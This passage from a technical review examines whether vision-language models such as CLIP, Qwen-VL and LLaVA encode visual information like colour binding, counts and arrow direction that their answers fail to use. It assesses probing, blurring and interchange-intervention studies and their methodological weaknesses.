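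Probes read the right colours and object types from the predicted vectors with more than 80% accuracy once training covered over 30% of the objects. For image vectors, they identified the right coloured objects less than 20% of the time, even with the largest networks and the most training data. Two learning methods based on decision trees gave similar results. CLIP seems to treat each coloured object largely as a special case. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this keeps the image and text encoders from agreeing on new objects. They are cautious, since a function too complex for these methods might be simple for another.

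Information that a probe can extract may also fail to carry over from one kind of picture to another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 image encoders on pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. The change from two to three always had a consistent direction in the encoder's representations within each kind of picture, but that direction carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of cases. It carried over more often in models like CLIP than in ordinary image classifiers.

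However, dual encoders can learn a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on symbolic scenes, using lists of tokens instead of pictures. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them before they could reliably recognise the others. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on unseen ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training rose from 30% to 40%.

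The models that generalised had vectors that a simple formula with multiplication could predict. Suppose red is (1, −1), blue is (−1, 1), cube is (1, 1) and sphere is (1, −1), and the $e$ term for each coloured object is the product of its two vectors, number by number. A red cube and a blue sphere then give

$$(1,-1) + (-1,-1) = (0,-2)$$

while a blue cube and a red sphere give

$$(-1,1) + (1,1) = (0,2)$$

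The two scenes differ although they contain the same colours and shapes. The same rule also gives a term for a coloured object that the model was not trained on. Uselis and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to CLIP's vectors, and it recovered the colours and object types but almost none of the coloured objects.

This shows that general binding is possible with a single vector per picture. It is weaker evidence about whether more web data would produce binding in CLIP, because the small models trained on lists of objects with swapped versions among the wrong answers, and ordinary captions rarely provide such swapped versions.

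## Encoded but not used: evidence from generative models

Probes often find the right answer in the hidden states of a generative model that gives the wrong one. CLIP can also leave encoded information unused, because its match score comes from a single comparison of two vectors. A generative model has many more chances to use what it encodes, since its answer can draw on the image in dozens of layers.

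Researchers tend to conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. A difference between the probe's score and the model's doesn't establish this by itself. The probe must detect what the question is about, and the probe and the model must be tested under comparable conditions. Researchers also have to change the information inside the model and check how this affects the answer.

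### Probes that outperform the model's answers

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) made an early version of the argument. Models at the time often failed to tell whether two circles overlapped. But linear probes could solve the task from the image features of small open models, before and after the connecting network that passes those features to the language model. The paper concluded that the language model had the information but failed to turn it into a correct answer.

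*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares generative models' answers with answers read directly from the vision encoder's features. It covers six visual tasks, including depth estimation and correspondence. In a correspondence question, the model has to say which of four labelled points matches a reference point. Open generative models often scored near chance, and their answers resembled those of blind baselines, which don't see the image. Reading the answer from the encoder's features worked far better.

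*Hidden in plain sight* tests three explanations. Readouts from later layers did about as well as the vision encoder, which suggests that the visual information did not degrade on its way through the model. Tuning up to ten extra prompt vectors brought only small gains, so the wording of the question was probably not the main problem. The researchers also fine-tuned the vision encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately. Fine-tuning the language model helped most, so the paper identifies it as the bottleneck.

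The readouts are good evidence that the information survives. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure, because the language model is usually the largest part and so has the most capacity to learn a new task. Fine-tuning it could therefore help the most even if the failure was in another part.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that a model may compare two shapes by comparing their names. This doesn't work for an unnamed point on a surface. The paper found that models do much better on things that have names, even when probes find enough information about both named and unnamed things. Teaching the models made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. But models trained directly on the comparison did better still, so they can learn to compare without names.

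### Where the gap opens

The size and location of the gap vary between models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) trained probes at successive stages and compared them with the text answers, here on photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset of labelled objects:

| Model | Probe, vision encoder | Probe, after connecting network | Probe, response stage | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 57.6% | 38.0% |
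| InstructBLIP | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.0% | 90.2% |

In BLIP-2, much of the information is no longer available to a probe by the response stage. InstructBLIP keeps it, but its text answers are 25 points less accurate than the probe. LLaVA-1.5 has almost no gap between probe and text accuracy at that stage, so not all generative models fail to express the information they encode.

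Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used scatter plots with 1 to 16 points to look for information that models encode but don't use. They asked the models five kinds of question, such as where the red square is or what the mean of all the points is. LLaMA-3.2 11B answered 55% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 7B 55.7% and InternVL3 14B 69.3%. Linear probes on all three vision encoders recovered the points' coordinates with 100% accuracy, even for combinations of x and y that were missing from the probes' training data.

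These figures can't be subtracted from each other, because many of the questions also require counting or arithmetic. A fairer comparison is between the probes and the coordinates the models list when asked. LLaMA-3.2 listed 91% correctly on the simplest plots but 20% on crowded ones, while InternVL3 stayed close to 100%. Most of InternVL3's errors must therefore arise after it has found the points.

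For the other two models, some of the information may not reach the language model in a usable form. Probes on LLaMA-3.2's language layers were never as accurate as those on its vision encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, probe accuracy dropped sharply after the vision encoder's output passed to the language model, and it did not recover. When Tartaglini and colleagues supplied the correct coordinates as text, both models improved substantially, so wrong coordinates had caused many of their errors. But supplying the coordinates lowered scores on questions about the overall pattern, such as which type of function fits the points, evidently because a list of coordinates is a poor basis for answering them.

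A wrong answer can also come from a missing fact. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, give the example of a model that recognises a pale tussock moth but wrongly places its native range in North America. A probe for the species would succeed while the answer failed, even if the model used the picture correctly. They repeat such questions with the name included. If the model then answers correctly, the model had stored the fact but did not retrieve it when given the picture without the name. Their probes only weakly predicted whether adding the name would help.

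### Comparing a trained probe with an untrained answer

*Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida, 2026) avoids the problem of extra steps by giving the probe and the model the same yes-or-no questions about text, page layouts, charts and simple images. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-VL-32B's answers, for the probe on its best-scoring layer, and for the model's answers after the researchers fine-tuned the whole language model on each task. Chance is 50%.

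| Question | Probe | Answer | Answer after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the background black?" | 92.8% | 68.0% | 92.3% |
| "Is the text in the image 'Spencerlan'?" | 79.8% | 54.4% | 68.1% |
| "Is the red boxed region a title?" | 92.9% | 66.5% | 83.4% |
| "Is Pale Green the minimum?" | 70.5% | 63.3% | 66.5% |

The probes trained on about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task, whereas the model received none before the first set of answers. Fine-tuning the model makes the comparison fairer and removes most of the gap for colours and shapes. On misspelled words, the fine-tuned model still scores 16 points below its own probe, and that gap is harder to attribute to a lack of training.

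The choice of questions also widened the gap. Kawasaki and colleagues removed 78% of the items, keeping only those that a smaller model of the same family, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had got wrong. The larger model probably shares some of the smaller one's weaknesses, so this filtering lowers its score. If the smaller model failed on the same yes-or-no questions, the right answer is always the opposite of the one it gave. A probe could then do well by detecting a tendency towards the same wrong answer in the larger model's states and reversing it, without any information about the picture.

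*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studied diagrams with five labelled nodes connected by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B identified the colour of an arrow 80.6% of the time, but its direction only 53.9% of the time. It judged whether a path connected two nodes with 55.9% accuracy. Chance is 50% for the direction and path tasks. Probes could still decode direction and paths, which the paper describes as a gap between internal signals and outputs.

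That gap may be small or absent. The study counts a probe as successful if it scores above chance, but the model's own scores of 53.9% and 55.9% are also above chance. The study describes the signal for paths as weak. For each layer, it also reports the probe score at the best of many image positions, chosen using the test data. With 200 test images, scores at a position that carries no information would vary around chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of many such positions could score well above 50%. The probes could also answer that the target was missing, which partly offsets this effect by lowering the score expected from guessing.

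In early trials, a probe could name the colour of node A from a patch that contained that colour, without identifying the node. To prevent this shortcut as well, the researchers added diagrams without the target node, so that the probe had to detect whether the node was there before naming its colour.

### When the probe fails too

If a probe can't recover information from the vision encoder, the encoder is a more likely source of the model's errors. *Response Wide Shut?* found that encoders captured little about how objects are arranged, which would limit any language model that relied on them.

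But some probes fail because of where they are placed. In Kawasaki and colleagues' study, probes on the average image token stayed near 50% accuracy. Because the image comes before the question, these tokens have the same states for "Is the background black?" and "Is the background white?", so a probe that reads only them can't answer both correctly.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 vision encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers, using the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as a reference. It treats scores near that reference as evidence that probes on averaged features recover little, but leaves open whether the information is absent.

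The language model may also infer information that individual image tokens don't contain. In Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams, properties of arrows were hard to decode from individual states of the vision encoder, but for most properties, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that named the target nodes. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues tested this by blocking attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's features already contain information the language model can read directly, and that it can make up for some of what weaker features lack.

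### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, compares probes with the effect of damaging the picture. Software finds the region the question is about and blurs it. The Visual Sensitivity Index then measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

$$\text{VSI}(x,q) = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\cdot \mid x,q)\,\|\,f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma,q)\big) = \sum_t f(t \mid x,q)\,\log\frac{f(t \mid x,q)}{f(t \mid x_\sigma,q)}$$

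Here $x$ is the picture, $x_\sigma$ the blurred version, $q$ the question and $f$ the probability of each token $t$. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.85, the index is 0.011. If blurring lowers it to 0.60, the index is 0.23. Zhang calls a sample insensitive when the index is below 0.05, so a sample where the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.78 still counts as insensitive.

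Between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. The main experiment used 83 samples that were insensitive for Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones with 72% to 79% accuracy, but the models' most probable token changed for only 2% to 11% of the samples. Zhang reports a gap between these figures of 0.66 to 0.71 and attributes it to a failure to pass visual information on to the output.

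The subtraction doesn't support that conclusion. A probe that has learned nothing would classify pictures as blurred or clear with 50% accuracy, so the gap would be 0.50 even if the model's answers never changed. The two figures also measure different things, because the best possible change rate is not 100%. A model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is there a dog?" should keep its answer if the blurred dog is still recognisable.

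The probe also has the wrong task. It detects blur, which a vision encoder could register without encoding whether the region shows a dog. Blur can be detectable but too weak to hide the answer, so the probes' success doesn't establish Zhang's claim that the blur was strong enough. On samples with a high index, the probes reached 86% to 91%, so the blur was easier to detect there and may also have removed more information.

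Finally, how Zhang selected the samples nearly guarantees the result for Qwen3-VL. With an index below 0.05, the most probable token can lose its place only if its probability was less than about 0.32 above the next token's. Zhang did not select the samples by the other five models' indices, so those models' change rates of 6% to 11% are more informative. However, the models tend to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This could be because the software blurred the wrong region or because the rest of the picture was enough to answer the question.

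Blurring the whole picture left only 6% of samples insensitive in Qwen3-VL, compared with 41.5% when only the region was blurred, so the model did use its images. Insensitive answers were also often correct. On POPE, Qwen3-VL's error rate was 10.5% in the fifth of samples with the lowest index and zero in the fifth with the highest. The pattern reversed on another benchmark, MMVP, where the error rate was 15% at the low end and 25% at the high end. The index measures how much an answer depends on one region, but a low value does not by itself indicate failure.

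### Swapping states between two pictures

Editing the picture so that the right answer changes avoids most of these problems. Zhou and colleagues, whose blurring experiments came up earlier, did this with 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with a third leg added. Other pairs used edited flags, logos and chess boards. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

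The researchers trained a probe for each layer on ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly. Each probe read the state of the prompt's last token, from which the model produces its answer, and gave probabilities for the numbers 1 to 9. For 49.8% of the edited pictures on which the model gave the usual count, the probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50%. The figure was 62.5% for the 7B version of the model. The later layers then favoured the usual count.

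This is better evidence than a blur detector, because the probe predicts the number of legs, which is the answer to the question. But success at any of many layers counts, so it would be useful to compare how often the probes give "three" a probability above 50% for the normal, two-legged ostrich. The probes' accuracy was also measured on ordinary photographs and may be lower on edited ones.

To find out whether these states affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues used an interchange intervention:

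1. Run the model on the two-legged ostrich with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" and record how strongly it favours "three" over "two".
2. Run it on the three-legged ostrich with the same question and save the last prompt token's state after layer $l$.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace that token's state after layer $l$ with the saved one. Leave every other token as it was.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the preference has moved towards "three".

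The preference is a margin, $t = z_{\text{edited}} - z_{\text{usual}}$, where $z$ is the model's raw score for each number. The effect of the swap is

$$\Delta t_l = t_{\text{swapped at } l} - t_{\text{normal}}$$

Swaps in the early layers had a negligible effect. The effect rose from 0.067 after layer 26 to 0.223 after layer 27, and was 0.301 after the last layer. In a finer test, almost all of the increase at layer 27 came from its attention step, which added 0.160 (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.233).

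The answer depends only on the last prompt token's final state, so swapping that state reproduces the edited run's output exactly. The last value, 0.301, is therefore the full average effect of editing the picture. It multiplies the odds of the edited count by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. If the odds were 100 to 1 for "two" over the edited count, they would still be 74 to 1 after the edit. Swapping after layer 26 transfers 22% of this small effect, and after layer 27 it transfers 74%.

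Zhou and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence is present in middle layers but has little influence until late. The swaps support a narrower claim, that the last prompt token's middle-layer state has little influence. The image tokens are still those of the two-legged ostrich, and the swapped token can collect information from them through attention in every later layer. The jump at layer 27 therefore suggests that much of the relevant information was stored in other tokens until then. A model that used everything it encoded about the legs could show the same pattern if the information reached the last token late. Swapping the image tokens at a middle layer would help to tell these explanations apart.

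The causal test covers only Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For the 7B version and a LLaVA model, Zhou and colleagues checked whether pairs with a larger change in the probe's reading also had a larger change in the output. The association was weak or variable in earlier layers and strong in late ones, where it reached about 0.8 on a scale similar to a correlation coefficient's. Some of the association in late layers is unavoidable, because the probe on the last layer reads the same state that the model uses to compute its output.

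### How interventions mislead

A swap can create a combination of states that the model never produces by itself. In the ostrich experiment, the last token's state comes from a picture with three legs and all the others come from a picture with two. If later layers handle this mixture badly, the change in output is due partly to the mismatch and partly to the information that was swapped in.

Replacing states with an average can be even less natural. Yoshida and colleagues took states from which a probe could read a property, replaced them with the mean over all images and positions, and compared the effect with that of replacing the same number of random positions. In a late layer of the vision encoder, accuracy on node shapes fell 55.7 points further than it did with random positions. The replaced patches clearly mattered, but they also contained the letter that identifies the node, so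 the drop does not show that the model used shape in particular. The test could not show whether the model used arrow direction, because accuracy on that property was already near chance and had almost no room to fall. Measuring a margin, as in the ostrich experiment, would solve that problem.

Replacing only part of a state can produce an effect that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion for swaps along a single direction. Take an invented state of two numbers. The first is −1 for two legs and +1 for three, but the output ignores it. The second affects the output, but is always 0, so the model uses neither number to count legs. A researcher now swaps only the component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

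$$(-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,1) = (0,1)$$

The output changes because the second number has become 1, which switches on a part of the state that was never active before the swap. This makes the diagonal wrongly appear to encode the number of legs in a form that the model uses. Swapping the whole state gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Zhou and colleagues avoided this illusion by swapping whole states, but a whole state contains much more than the number of legs.

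### Information, use and error

Harding's three criteria for representation are information, use and possible error. In about half of the model's failures, the probes give reasonable evidence of information about the number of legs. The evidence of use is less complete. Late states affect the preference for "three" over "two", but the two pictures' states may also differ in other respects, such as how unusual the animal looks. To show that the count itself causes the effect, researchers could insert a state from a different three-legged animal and check whether the preference moves in the same way.

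The criterion of error suggests another explanation for the wrong answers. In many failures, the late probes favour "two" for a picture with three legs. If the model's answer follows that late state, the model is using its information as usual, but the state misrepresents the picture. This differs from encoding the right count and not using it, though both could happen in the same model. An earlier state could encode the right count but have little effect on the answer, while a later state encodes the wrong count and determines the answer.

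*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the error criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. It also objects to tying representation to a task, because such claims are less general. But the link to a task is useful for comparing probes with answers, because a model might use an arrow's direction when it describes a diagram but not when it answers a question about the same arrow.

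### Recovering the right answer

An intervention that corrects a model's wrong answers without training is stronger evidence that the model had usable information. Liu et al. (2026) did this in *Seeing but Not Believing* by masking the image to highlight the regions that deep layers attend to, and accuracy rose consistently in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put solved examples in the prompt instead. The questions are about how many legs an animal has, its colour, the shape of traffic signs, and the direction and position of objects. Some pictures are ordinary and others contradict expectations, such as a three-legged peacock or a diamond-shaped stop sign. The solved examples come from the same task, and they balance the answers where possible so that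 the model can't simply copy the most frequent one.

| Model | Change with 16 examples, unexpected pictures | Change with 16 examples, ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +15.1 points | −1.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | +27.2 points | +2.9 points |

The researchers argue that the examples do more than teach the answer format, since learning the format should help on both ordinary and unexpected pictures. This is only partly convincing, because accuracy on ordinary pictures was already near its maximum. The examples may also have taught the model to distrust the usual answer, as accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 6 to 7 points in the counting task. But accuracy on unexpected pictures rose by about 30 points, and a model that merely avoided the usual answer would have lost far more on the ordinary ones, so the model must have used the picture to tell the two kinds apart.

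In a further experiment, which used no examples, Wang and colleagues identified image tokens whose states translate into words such as "peacock" and blocked the models from using them when answering. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on counting legs rose from 40.9% to 58.8%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's rose by 14.2 points. Blocking the same number of random tokens helped less. The remaining tokens therefore contained information about the legs that the models could use once the cue to the usual answer was gone.

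The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL gained less from the examples, and their gains were less specific to unexpected pictures. The benefit was also smaller for animals with four or five legs. On plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, where no expectation about animals could interfere, the examples raised accuracy for some numbers but lowered it for others, including 10 and 15.
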